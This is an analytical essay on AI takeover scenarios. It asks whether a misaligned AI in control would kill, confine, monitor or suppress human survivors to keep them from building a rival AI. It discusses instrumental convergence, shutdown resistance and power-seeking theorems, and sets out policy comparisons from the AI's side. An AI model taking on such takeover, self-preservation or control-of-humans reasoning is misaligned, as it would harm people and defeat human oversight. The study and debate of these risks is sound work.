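# Would an AI in control have to stop humans from rebuilding technology?

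## The argument and what it assumes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Writers on the subject have mostly asked whether humans would survive. A narrower question is what the AI would do with any survivors, and whether it would have to stop them from rebuilding the technology they had lost. One argument that it would is that people who built one powerful AI might build a second, or weapons nearly as dangerous, and an AI with plans of its own could not accept that risk.

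The argument is about what an AI that has taken control, with or without a fight, would do when humans start to rebuild technology. In the scenario, governments and armies no longer decide anything important, and the power stations, chip factories and data centres are either destroyed or working for the AI. Some humans remain, perhaps a few thousand or perhaps billions, and eventually a group of them gets a generator running, then a foundry.

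### Misalignment, takeover and disempowerment

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers and humanity intend. The worry comes from how companies make these systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which training repeatedly adjusts towards values that give better answers. Nobody writes the goals in, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, argue that a system trained this way can end up with goals its makers never chose. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and humans then invented sweeteners that provide none.

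The suppression argument assumes that alignment is hard and that a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A review of the book in Lawfare lists both as unsettled questions, and many people doubt that AI will lead to catastrophe.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys the routes to AI takeover that researchers have proposed. They range from a single system that behaves well until it can win and then turns on its makers, to people handing over one function after another, in the economy, politics and daily life, until they can no longer take any of them back. The suppression argument applies to either route because it depends only on there being a controlling AI afterwards, meaning a misaligned AI, or group of AIs, that holds effectively all power.

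Humans are disempowered if they survive under such an AI but have no say over the future at large. This describes their political position, not their standard of living. They could have hospitals and electric light, or they could live by herding goats. Industrial suppression means that the AI also stops survivors from rebuilding any industry above a set level, and the claim that it would do so needs a separate argument.

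That argument relies on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it serves another goal. Someone who hates driving, for example, may still want a car to get to work. The standard example in AI safety is shutdown. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that an AI might resist being switched off because shutdown would hinder its objectives, whatever they are. It could do so without fearing death or disliking the person switching it off. A rival AI, meaning one that survivors build or restore and that does not share the controlling AI's goals, would be a similar obstacle and possibly a worse one, since it could take the controlling AI's resources and use them for something else.

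### From Bostrom to Soares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early and compact version of the point in the preface to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Amadori and colleagues quote the line. Once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, Bostrom wrote, it would prevent humans from replacing it or changing its preferences. (A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best human minds at practically everything.)

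The remark is about why humanity may get only one attempt at building such a machine safely. It leaves open the machine's method of prevention. Killing everyone would work, and so might guarding the world's chip factories. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which must be capable of preventing "any threats to its own existence and supremacy". A controlling AI that fits this definition can stop a rival, but neither the definition nor the line in the preface establishes whether it would have to suppress all industry to do so.

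Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned of these dangers for two decades. He added the point that humans could try again. His 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* answers people who hope that an AI indifferent to humanity would leave it alone. Most of the post is about resources. Soares argues that such an AI would harvest the biosphere's energy along with everything else, and that if it enclosed the sun to collect the far greater energy there, the Earth would freeze.

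Soares thinks those considerations are enough, but adds another. A humanity that has just produced one superintelligence "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". He grants that humans on their own might stand no chance against the first machine, but the danger is what they could build next. The AI could make all of its infrastructure robust against whatever they built, but he thinks taking the humans apart would be easier. He adds in a footnote that it is also easier than monitoring them. He concludes that the AI should deal with the problem early.

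More recent statements of the case rest mainly on the resource argument. Asked for the basic case on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares answered that AIs which do not care about people will use the world's resources for their own ends, and that "we tend to die as a side effect". AI Frontiers gives the book's reasoning in the same terms and compares humans to orangutans, whose forests people clear without bearing them any ill will. The online companion to the book's fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, lists among the questions the book addresses why an AI would not leave humans alone in so large a universe.

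This emphasis on resources makes sense if the aim is to show that everyone dies. If the hunt for resources kills everyone, the AI never has to consider what humans might build later. The point about rivals matters only if the AI has what it needs and people are still alive, which the resource argument is supposed to rule out.

### Killing and suppressing

Soares cites the danger of a second superintelligence as a reason for an AI to kill humans. The suppression argument starts from the same danger but assumes that the AI does not kill them, so it concludes only that if the AI tolerates survivors, it must stop them from rebuilding.

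Soares's reasons mostly don't carry over to this claim. His post compares killing humans with two alternatives, hardening the AI's infrastructure and monitoring humans, and concludes each time that killing is easier. He doesn't compare the alternatives with each other, because his argument doesn't require it. If killing is ruled out, the post shows only that the AI has lost what Soares considers its easiest option. The rest of the post is as consistent with an AI that hardens its own defences and lets people build whatever they like as with one that destroys every foundry.

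Soares mentions something close to suppression in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. A commenter had objected that if humans would probably survive in some form, it was misleading to tell the public that they would die. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that it would be "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level", but he gave that outcome a low probability. The commenter answered that he had been thinking of humans who keep a small share of resources, and that the AI could avoid both the confinement and the low technology by giving up very little.

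Neither side of that exchange defended the suppression argument. Soares expected people to die, and his critic thought that an AI willing to spare them could also let them have technology. Anyone who defends the argument takes a position between the two, and has to explain why an AI would make the effort to keep people alive but deny them a power grid.

Another commenter complained that Soares wrote of "the AI" as though there could be only one. The reply was that several AIs could agree on how to divide the gains and leave humanity out of the negotiations. For survivors, that would feel much like living under a single ruler. For the suppression argument, a group of AIs counts as one controlling AI as long as its members follow the same policy on humans.

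### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument has five premises.

1. The controlling AI tolerates survivors.
2. It has long-term goals that a rival could thwart.
3. Survivors left free to rebuild might produce a rival AI, or weapons, that could thwart those goals.
4. Preventing this costs the AI less than the loss it would otherwise expect.
5. No milder policy prevents it as well at a similar cost.

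Therefore the controlling AI stops all rebuilding.

"All" can't be taken literally, since even a hammer is technology. It sensibly means that the AI picks a level of industry and stops humans from exceeding it. The earlier the AI thinks it has to act in the development from hand tools to computers, the lower that level will be.

**The AI tolerates survivors.** If it doesn't, there is no one to stop from rebuilding, and Soares's conclusion may well be right. The toleration also has to last, because an AI that puts up with humans only until it can conveniently get rid of them would have little use for permanent control of their industry. The AI's reason for sparing people could also affect how it treats them afterwards. An AI that wants living humans as specimens can keep them at an Iron Age level of technology, but one that cares even a little about how their lives go has some motive to let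 them have medicine and the factories that make it.

**It has long-term goals that a rival could thwart.** This premise gives the AI a motive to stop humans from rebuilding. If survivors would need a century to make advanced chips again, an AI that cares only about the next ten years can ignore them. The same is true of an AI that only has to finish a task, such as settling a question in mathematics. An AI that wants to go on shaping the world for millions of years has a reason to stop them, because a rival could at any point shut it down, rewrite its goals or take what it owns. A rival must also be able to affect whether the goals are met. If the AI has already sent out probes that nobody on Earth can catch, a rival built on Earth later can't change what those probes achieve.

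**Survivors might produce a rival or weapons that could thwart those goals.** This premise combines two claims, and if either is false, the AI has nothing to prevent. The first is that survivors could build such a thing at all, which depends on what knowledge and machinery they still have, how many they are and how long they get. The second is that it would be strong enough to matter by the time they built it. This second claim is in tension with one of the main explanations of how an AI could come to hold all power in the first place. Amadori and colleagues describe a view on which the leader in automated AI research pulls further and further ahead until nobody can catch up. A reader who accepts that view has to explain how people starting again from scrap could threaten the AI. Weapons may be an easier case than a rival AI, since a weapon can do great damage without being more intelligent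 than its target. But destroying one of the AI's sites on Earth would not thwart its goals if it had sites across the solar system.

**Prevention costs less than the expected loss.** A danger can be real and still not worth guarding against, and this premise says that the danger from survivors is worth it. The comparison is simple to write down if the AI weighs its options by expected value. Measure everything as a share of the total value that the AI hopes to secure. Let *p* be the chance that survivors, left alone, produce something that does serious damage, and let *r* be the chance that remains under suppression. Let *d* be the share of value lost if the damage occurs, and *c* the share that suppression uses up. The premise then says that

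*c* < (*p* − *r*) × *d*.

As an invented example, if *p* is one in a thousand, *r* is practically zero and *d* is one in a hundred, the AI's expected loss from leaving survivors alone is one part in 100,000 of everything it wants. Suppression is worthwhile if it takes less than that. The size of the AI's ambitions does not settle the question by itself, because an AI with a galaxy to lose also has a galaxy's resources for guards. The answer depends on the ratio of what suppression takes to what the AI stands to lose.

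**No milder policy works as well at a similar cost.** The premise about cost compares suppression only with doing nothing, but the AI has many options in between. It might allow industry and block only independent AI and dangerous weapons, confine the survivors, or wait for a specific threat and then strike. For each policy, the AI can work out its cost and the danger that would remain.

The first four premises can all hold while the conclusion is false. In the invented example, suppression might remove the danger entirely with a loss of two parts in a million, compared with ten for doing nothing. A milder policy might lose one part in a million and leave a one-in-a-million chance of a damaging rival. That remaining danger adds only a hundredth of a part to the expected loss, so the milder policy is better than suppression and the AI lets the foundries run.

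The argument also requires suppression to be strictly better than any milder policy. If a milder policy works equally well and uses the same resources, an AI that is indifferent to how survivors live could choose either, so the argument would show only that it may suppress them, not that it must. An AI that spared people because it cared slightly about their lives would favor the milder policy, because suppression would make them miserable.

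## What a controlling AI could do about survivors

An AI in control would have to suppress technology only if every milder policy were worse for it, so testing the argument requires a list of those policies. People who debate the question have not agreed on one. They mention options in passing, and by "controlling humans" they can mean anything from confining people to a village without metal to placing inspectors in a modern city. Six policies cover most of what they have in mind.

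### Six policies

| Policy | What the AI forbids | What it watches | When it acts | Life it leaves humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Human survival | Hiding places, until nobody remains | At once | None |
| Industrial suppression | All industry above a set level, whatever its purpose | Furnaces, mines, engines, power lines | When any site passes the level | Farming and handicraft, or less |
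| Selective control | Independent AI, the compute to run it, and listed weapons | Chips, large computers, certain laboratories and materials | When someone starts a forbidden project or blocks an inspection | Possibly modern or better, under inspection |
| Confinement | Leaving a set area, or sending machines or signals out of it | The border | When something crosses | Whatever people can build inside |
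| Reactive defence | Nothing in advance | Signs of an attack or a rival AI | When a specific threat appears | Free development, with the risk of a sudden strike |
| Neglect | Nothing | Nothing | Never on purpose | Whatever people can build, if the AI's own projects leave the Earth habitable |

An AI could let everyone live a normal lifespan and then let civilisation end. For the suppression argument, this counts as killing, because after a century the AI has nobody left to restrain. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* left this case out when giving rough odds on how many people a takeover would kill.

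Another commenter there thought that the AI would find it easier to destroy all technological infrastructure than to kill everyone, since eight billion people without technology could not soon build a rival superintelligence. The commenter granted that most people depend on a global supply chain and might fare just as badly without it. If the AI destroyed every factory and then stopped paying attention, it would be neglecting the survivors, though they would need a long time to build anything of interest. To suppress industry, it would have to intervene whenever somebody started to rebuild.

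The most detailed sketch of selective control comes from the same thread. It gives each human several superintelligent AI police, who also look after the human habitat and control its technical infrastructure. Survivors have electricity, but the AI runs the power grid and so doesn't need to inspect it.

An AI could confine survivors to a large space or a small one. Soares conceded in his replies that humanity might get a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer", in an alien zoo, or even around a star if it was lucky. In each of these places, the AI would have to guard the boundary but could ignore what people did inside it.

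Reactive defence is easy to confuse with selective control, but it requires evidence that a particular machine or weapon could hurt the AI, so the AI still has to keep watch. Selective control targets a type of machine or weapon, even when its owners are harmless. An AI that treats every working chip factory as a specific threat is therefore using selective control.

An AI that neglects survivors could still protect itself. It could harden its machines until nothing on Earth could damage them, then ignore people without watching or restraining them. A commenter compared this to how people treat ants: many would like to be rid of them, but exterminating them isn't worth the effort. The comparison makes neglect sound safer than it is, because the AI's largest projects could still make the Earth uninhabitable.

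An AI could also mix these policies. It might confine humans to Earth and control their compute while they are there.

### Five hard cases

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular objects. Only four policies need checking, because nobody would be left to own the objects if the AI killed the survivors, and all of the objects would be allowed if it neglected them.

| May survivors have it? | Industrial suppression | Selective control | Confinement | Reactive defence |
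|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forge | Depends on the level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A radio | No | Yes | Yes, for use inside the border | Yes |
| A hospital computer | No | Yes, with limits | Yes | Yes |
| A power station | No | Yes, perhaps with a meter | Yes | Yes |
| A chip factory | No | No, unless the AI runs it | Yes | Yes, until someone uses it to build a threat |

A village smith with a charcoal forge makes ploughshares and knives. If the AI sets the technology ceiling at an Iron Age level, the smith can keep working. But a good smith can also make parts for a steam engine, so an AI that wants a wide margin of safety would set the ceiling lower and close the forge. Under selective control, the AI would have no reason to interfere with the smith.

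A short-range voice radio is harmless, but a pre-industrial ceiling would still stop people from making one, because it rules out the workshops that produce batteries, drawn wire, and valves or transistors. Under selective control, people could talk by radio as much as they liked, and the AI might even prefer that they did, since radio is easy to overhear. Under confinement, radio is harder to allow because a signal can carry a program. People could use a strong transmitter pointed at the sky to send one past the border without leaving.

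Hospital computers complicate selective control. One machine that runs a scanner can't train a powerful AI, but ten thousand of them wired together might, and an inspector looking at a single machine couldn't tell which use its owners intended. The AI could still let patients get their scans by limiting the total number of machines, sealing each one so that it runs only hospital software, or keeping the hardware itself and providing scans as a service.

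A power station can supply a dairy or a data centre, so an AI practising selective control might want to know where the electricity goes. It might also put a nuclear plant on its weapons list because of the fuel, a concern that doesn't apply to a hydroelectric dam.

A chip factory is the first step in rebuilding that both suppression and selective control would block. The AI could still make limited chips and hand them out, so survivors wouldn't have to do without them.

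The two policies therefore differ on technology between the forge and the chip factory, or between the radio and the chip factory if the AI sets a generous level. That range includes electric light, refrigeration, railways and most of modern medicine. Survivors would care about it more than any other, and anyone arguing for suppression has to justify blocking all of it.

### From preventing rivals to preventing industry

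A controlling AI might not have to prevent industry to prevent rival AIs. To build a rival, survivors would need metal, electricity, chips, software and people who understood how to use them, so withholding any one of these would be enough. Stopping survivors from rebuilding technology would withhold nearly all of them, starting with some of the most basic. Withholding only chips would prevent a rival just as well, if the controlling AI could enforce it.

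A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* disputed Soares's claim that the AI would kill humans to stop them from building a second one. The commenter argued that the AI could take all the GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and a competitor would then no longer be a serious threat. They saw only "a very narrow range of possibilities" in which fear of a second AI would be the AI's sole reason for killing everyone. The objection also counts against the need to stop humans from rebuilding technology in general. But humans could make a weapon such as an engineered virus without a chip factory, so selective control would have to cover some laboratories as well as computing hardware.

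People who want to stop humanity from building a superintelligence have a similar design problem, and their solutions leave the foundries open. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at Soares's institute, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could go on using current, safe AI applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties would not trust each other. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that governments can permit more AI activity if inspectors are better able to check that nobody is doing dangerous work. It also suggests kill-switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres.

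A controlling AI would presumably have better inspectors than any government, and it wouldn't need anyone's consent. But the people drafting these agreements want to keep their technology, whereas an AI that cares nothing for human welfare gains nothing by sparing foundries. The proposals are therefore some evidence that it is possible to ban rivals without banning industry, but they aren't evidence that an AI would take the trouble.

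An AI might have to forbid harmless technology along with dangerous technology for several reasons. The most obvious is that it might not be able to tell them apart in time. If a network of hospital computers looked the same from outside whether it was storing X-rays or training a rival AI, the AI in control would have to forbid the computers. If it couldn't tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, it would have to forbid both.

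The last step might also be too fast for the AI to stop. Even if it could recognise a rival, survivors with an ordinary modern economy might finish building one before it could respond. It would then have to stop them earlier, and how much earlier would depend on where its guards were. Inspectors in the building could act within minutes, while a guard post near Neptune would get the news about four hours late because of the speed of light. An AI that had moved to another star and left no guards behind would hear years later, so it might want to stop survivors at a much earlier stage.

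A third possibility is that the AI can't list everything it would need to forbid. Selective control covers only the dangers the AI has thought of, so a general ban has an advantage if a free industrial society might stumble on a new one. Soares stresses in a footnote that humans would try to subvert monitoring. They would also try to subvert suppression, so this favors a general ban only if a program is much easier to hide than a smelter. The AI might also prefer a general ban if inspecting a laboratory took far more effort than destroying it.

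All of these are claims about the AI's limits, and they become harder to believe as it becomes more capable. An AI that understands more science than any survivor is unlikely to be surprised by their discoveries, and it doesn't need to ban buildings if it can put a guard in every one. Suppression makes most sense for an AI that was strong enough to take over but is still too weak, or too far away, to monitor people closely.

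### Which policies leave a way back

Writers on existential risk use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction and also for disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. Bostrom defines it as either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes both in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and considers them essentially equivalent.

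*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes two outcomes besides extinction: an unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. Killing the survivors would cause extinction. Holding them at a low enough level of technology would cause an unrecoverable collapse, though an unusual one, because they might be able to rebuild if the AI didn't keep stopping them. Milder policies are harder to classify because they might leave people comfortable.

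Greaves thinks that a catastrophe can be existential even if humanity has a small chance of recovering from it. In her example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has hardly reduced it. Greaves thinks this gets the case wrong, and would rather measure the loss in expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability.

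By that standard the six policies differ less than they seem to. Killing the survivors leaves no chance of recovery. Under suppression, they can recover only if the AI breaks down or stops enforcing the policy, and they would then begin with hand tools. Under selective control they would also have to wait for the AI to fail, but they would then have engineers, electricity and libraries. Under reactive defence they could rebuild much of their technology on their own, but would have to hide the last stage from the AI. Under neglect the AI would not try to stop them.

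Control can mean control over one's own affairs or over the wider world, and confinement could leave people with only the first. Inside a well-guarded border, they could govern themselves completely and might even build an AI that served them, but they would remain disempowered because they would have no say over anything outside. The same could be true under neglect, if the AI had already taken everything else.

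### Permanent disempowerment without suppression

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) describes a future of this kind, in which humans live well but never regain influence. Nesov assumes that the AIs value humanity slightly, about as much as people would value a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could preserve using few resources and at no risk to themselves. He thinks it is good news for humans that advanced AIs would have no use for them. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, but the AIs would want nothing from humans and so would have no instrumental reason to make their lives bad. The AIs could also give humans good lives with a very small share of their resources.

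Humans would lose everything outside the allotment. They couldn't grow to match the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, their small share would limit how long they could last.

In the comments, Nesov estimates a 20% or so chance of extinction, about a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future that goes badly against what people would want. That leaves more than a 75% chance of comfortable disempowerment. These are personal guesses, and he agrees that the argument fails if the AIs don't care about humanity at all. One commenter called the balance very fragile, because AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued humans a little more would share power with them.

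In his scenario, the AIs also make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. People would then live in an environment that the AIs compute for them. They could have a forge or a chip factory inside it, but they couldn't reach the hardware that runs it. He says that this arrangement wouldn't require altering anyone's mind to prevent thoughts of rebellion.

The disempowerment might not be permanent if the AI dropped even that restraint. Suppose it does not interfere with survivors on Earth or limit their industry, and they take a thousand years to recover and build starships. Nesov cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and says that the expansion of the universe puts another one out of reach every few years. A thousand years of delay would therefore put only a few hundred of them out of reach. If the rest were empty, the survivors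 could still have nearly all of them.

But the AI left a thousand years earlier, so if its probes are as fast as the survivors', it reaches every galaxy a thousand years before them. The survivors can't count on better technology either. Nesov argues, in discussing meetings with aliens, that civilisations which have reached the limits of technology will be evenly matched, so what matters is who can hold a territory. The same reasoning applies to a recovered humanity, which would have one galaxy against an equally advanced opponent with billions, even if it kept the whole Milky Way. Humans would therefore have no say over the future at large even if the AI let every factory on Earth run.

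This works only after the AI has spread. Before its probes leave, survivors who rebuild quickly could still compete with it for the universe, and a rival AI could do so sooner. Nesov thinks this period might last longer than people expect. In one of his scenarios, the first human-level AIs realise that they can't yet build a superintelligence safely, even for themselves, and enforce a pause that may last decades. They would have a strong reason to stop reckless humans and reckless AIs from building one. They would need to forbid the dangerous research, but industry as a whole could continue.

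The claim also has to hold after the AI has spread beyond Earth. If its distant colonies drifted away from its goals, some of them might choose to give humans a larger share. Nesov assumes that competent AIs would prevent such drift. A rival on Earth might still destroy whatever the first AI kept nearby, so the AI could have a reason to guard against survivors there even if they had no chance of recovering control.

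Whether Nesov's future is an existential catastrophe depends on what made the lost galaxies valuable. It probably is one by Ord's definition, because humanity has lost nearly all of its long-term potential. It doesn't fit his description of a dystopia, though, because people's lives are good. Greaves points out that a takeover by other beings need not be a catastrophe if they fill the future with lives that go well, so the answer depends partly on what the AI does with its share.

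She also holds that a permanent dictatorship can be a catastrophe before anyone has evidence that it is permanent. Survivors under neglect could live in such a catastrophe for centuries without knowing it. They might rebuild their cities without interference, believe they had recovered, and learn only from their telescopes that the AI had taken the rest of the universe.

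## Why an AI would spare humans and still guard against them

An AI would suppress industry only if it cared enough about keeping control to act against a danger that may be centuries away, yet left alive the people who could cause it. The first two premises of the argument require both. These conditions conflict, because the more an AI worries about rivals, the more reason it has to kill everyone. Something must stop it from doing so, and whatever stops it will also affect how much technology it lets people have.

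### Reasons to leave humans alive

The AI might care about humans a little. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that very little care would be enough for it to spare them. He guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

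Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, argued in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could easily care a bit about the civilisation that made it. People would give up a tiny share of what they have for many things, including fictional characters and gods they are fairly sure don't exist, and he thinks an AI's preferences will also form messily. Soares replied that an AI might well care about something rather like humans but could then build an improved version, which he doesn't count as human survival. He compared this to how people who preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

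How a slightly concerned AI would treat survivors depends on what it is concerned about. Greenblatt points out that a very weak motive might not stop it from boiling the oceans while it kept people in a shelter, or from scanning their brains and running them as software for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. People in a shelter would not build industry, so the AI would have none to suppress. Preserving the whole Earth would take more, though probably less than a billionth of its resources. An AI that did so presumably cares how people live, and taking away their hospitals would undo part of what it was trying to preserve.

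Another commenter under Soares's post described a motive closer to respect than to affection. An AI trained on human culture might learn not to trample on beings that already exist. It wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. This motive fits neglect or reactive defence, but it fits suppression badly because the AI would have to keep interfering in one village after another for as long as people lived there.

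Aliens that the AI meets later might also offer it something in return for keeping humans alive, and so might parties it never meets. Some decision theorists think that two agents can bargain without contact if each can predict what the other would do in return, which they call acausal trade. The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will reward good behaviour. In each case, how people live would depend on what the other party wants. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, and a buyer of records doesn't need living humans. A buyer who wanted humans to flourish would want them to have cities. Trade would give the AI a reason to suppress industry only if the other party wanted human societies kept primitive.

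A third possibility is that the AI needs people. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied in a post that killing everyone this way would probably doom the AI too. Power stations need human crews and a supply of spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated that people have created. Much of the knowledge it depends on is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could learn to do all this itself, but it would need practice to be sure of succeeding, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. One reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because AI Impacts never tried to solve them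 from the AI's side. For instance, an AI with a few robots might run on scavenged chips and solar panels while it learned to make its own.

As long as the AI depends on people, it has to keep human-staffed power stations and chip factories running. It therefore can't suppress industry at the time when humans could most easily build a rival. It would have to settle for selective control and track where the chips go. It would also have less than full power, since the workers could walk out. Once robots can do the work, the AI loses this reason to spare people. If it has no other reason by then, it can kill them instead of keeping them from rebuilding technology.

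Finally, some people might survive because the AI couldn't find or reach them. This is most likely if the AI is fairly weak, or if it won through a disaster that missed a few islands and valleys. It wouldn't have chosen to spare these people, and would feel no goodwill towards them. The AI couldn't supervise people it couldn't find, but it could detect industry more easily than a family in a forest, because furnaces give off heat and transmitters give off radio waves. It might therefore strike wherever it detected a workshop, using the workshop to locate people it wanted dead. It would kill everyone nearby if that were as easy as wrecking the furnace. To survivors, these strikes would look just like an effort to suppress industry, and they might learn to live without metal.

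### How often anyone would be left

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he shows how he reaches the numbers.

He starts with industrial expansion. An AI that builds as fast as it can would make the Earth uninhabitable unless it had some motive not to. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from its own preferences or from trade, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that it wouldn't accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might neglect something it cares about so little, as people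 and organisations usually do with their smallest priorities. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

He then adjusts the figure in humanity's favor, because the motive might be large (he gives this a 30% chance) and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He estimates about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

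He considers the other causes of extinction less likely, giving 4% to an AI that actively wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and 5% to the takeover itself, since killing people might help an AI win or keep power afterwards. This brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points and gives the overall figure of one half.

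The suppression argument applies only if some humans survive a takeover, and by Greenblatt's numbers some do in three out of four. Most of those survivors are alive because the AI cares about them or because someone offers it something in return for sparing them. He thinks an AI with effectively all power and neither motive would let everyone die. So when humans survive, the AI usually has some reason to treat them well.

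Others think an AI is much less likely to care. Soares thinks getting one to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A reader of Greenblatt's post put the chance of slight concern from all sources at no more than 10–15%, including about 1% for preferences left over from training and 5–10% for trade with aliens. The reader argued that people who could make an AI care about real humans would probably have prevented the takeover too, and that an AI whose training went half right would be more likely to fill the world with crude simulations of humans who praised it. If Greenblatt's 85% is replaced with 15% and his other figure is unchanged, small motives protect people in only about one takeover in eight.

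Neither estimate supports the suppression argument much. If AIs usually care a little about humans, survivors are common, but the AI has a reason to be generous to them. If AIs hardly ever care, there are few survivors to suppress.

### The case that an AI would prevent rivals

The AI must also want to stop rivals from appearing. Writers on AI risk usually infer this from the idea that the same means serve very different goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed a similar idea, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that a few things would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence,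 keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Even an AI that wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would calculate fewer if a rival took its computers. Bostrom concludes that such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

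Bostrom's discussion of resources also suggests why an AI might bother with a small threat. Once it can build probes that copy themselves, it can get new resources with very little effort, and it could go on strengthening its defences long after each addition has stopped making much difference. In another example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them and then spends its remaining resources repeatedly checking that there are 32. An AI like this might worry about a village forge. It could close the forge or put another wall around its own machines. Bostrom warns that convergent reasons let us predict the ends an AI will pursue but not the specific actions it will take.

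Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this reasoning into a theorem in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the result before criticising it. The model has a single agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

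Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most the agent can collect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent can expect to do from a given state before its goal is specified.

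The theorem shows that one state tends to have more power than another if the paths open from it include a copy of all the paths open from the other, perhaps under different labels. "Tends" means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options also tends to be the best choice.

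Shutdown is the main application. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever. In a simple example, an agent that stays on can settle in any of three other states, and it cares mostly about where it ends up. If we randomly assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, shutdown has only a one in four chance of getting the highest reward. Otherwise, the agent does better by staying on.

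The theorem gives some support to the second premise, because being switched off by a rival would put the controlling AI in the state with the fewest options. But the model includes no rival and no survivors. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad thinks arguments like these mix up three claims: that power might help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent might seek power, and that it might seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

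Thorstad also argues that counting shuffled rewards leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose that engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same theorem most agents would go there and stay. We could reply that a clever agent would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, but that reply relies on assumptions about what the agent values, not on counting options. Thorstad makes a similar point about training. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The fact that someone could swap those two values on paper doesn't mean he was lucky not to grow up with them reversed.

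Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AIs would disempower humanity, while the suppression argument begins after that has happened. If the AI seized power by force, it has already shown that it will sacrifice human interests to get what it wants, which makes the bank robbery comparison much weaker. But if people handed over control one function at a time, the AI may never have wanted power, and we can't infer much from its position about what it would do to keep it. Thorstad's distinction between finding something useful and pursuing it matters in both cases, because an AI could be better off without rivals and still not think that preventing them was worth the trouble.

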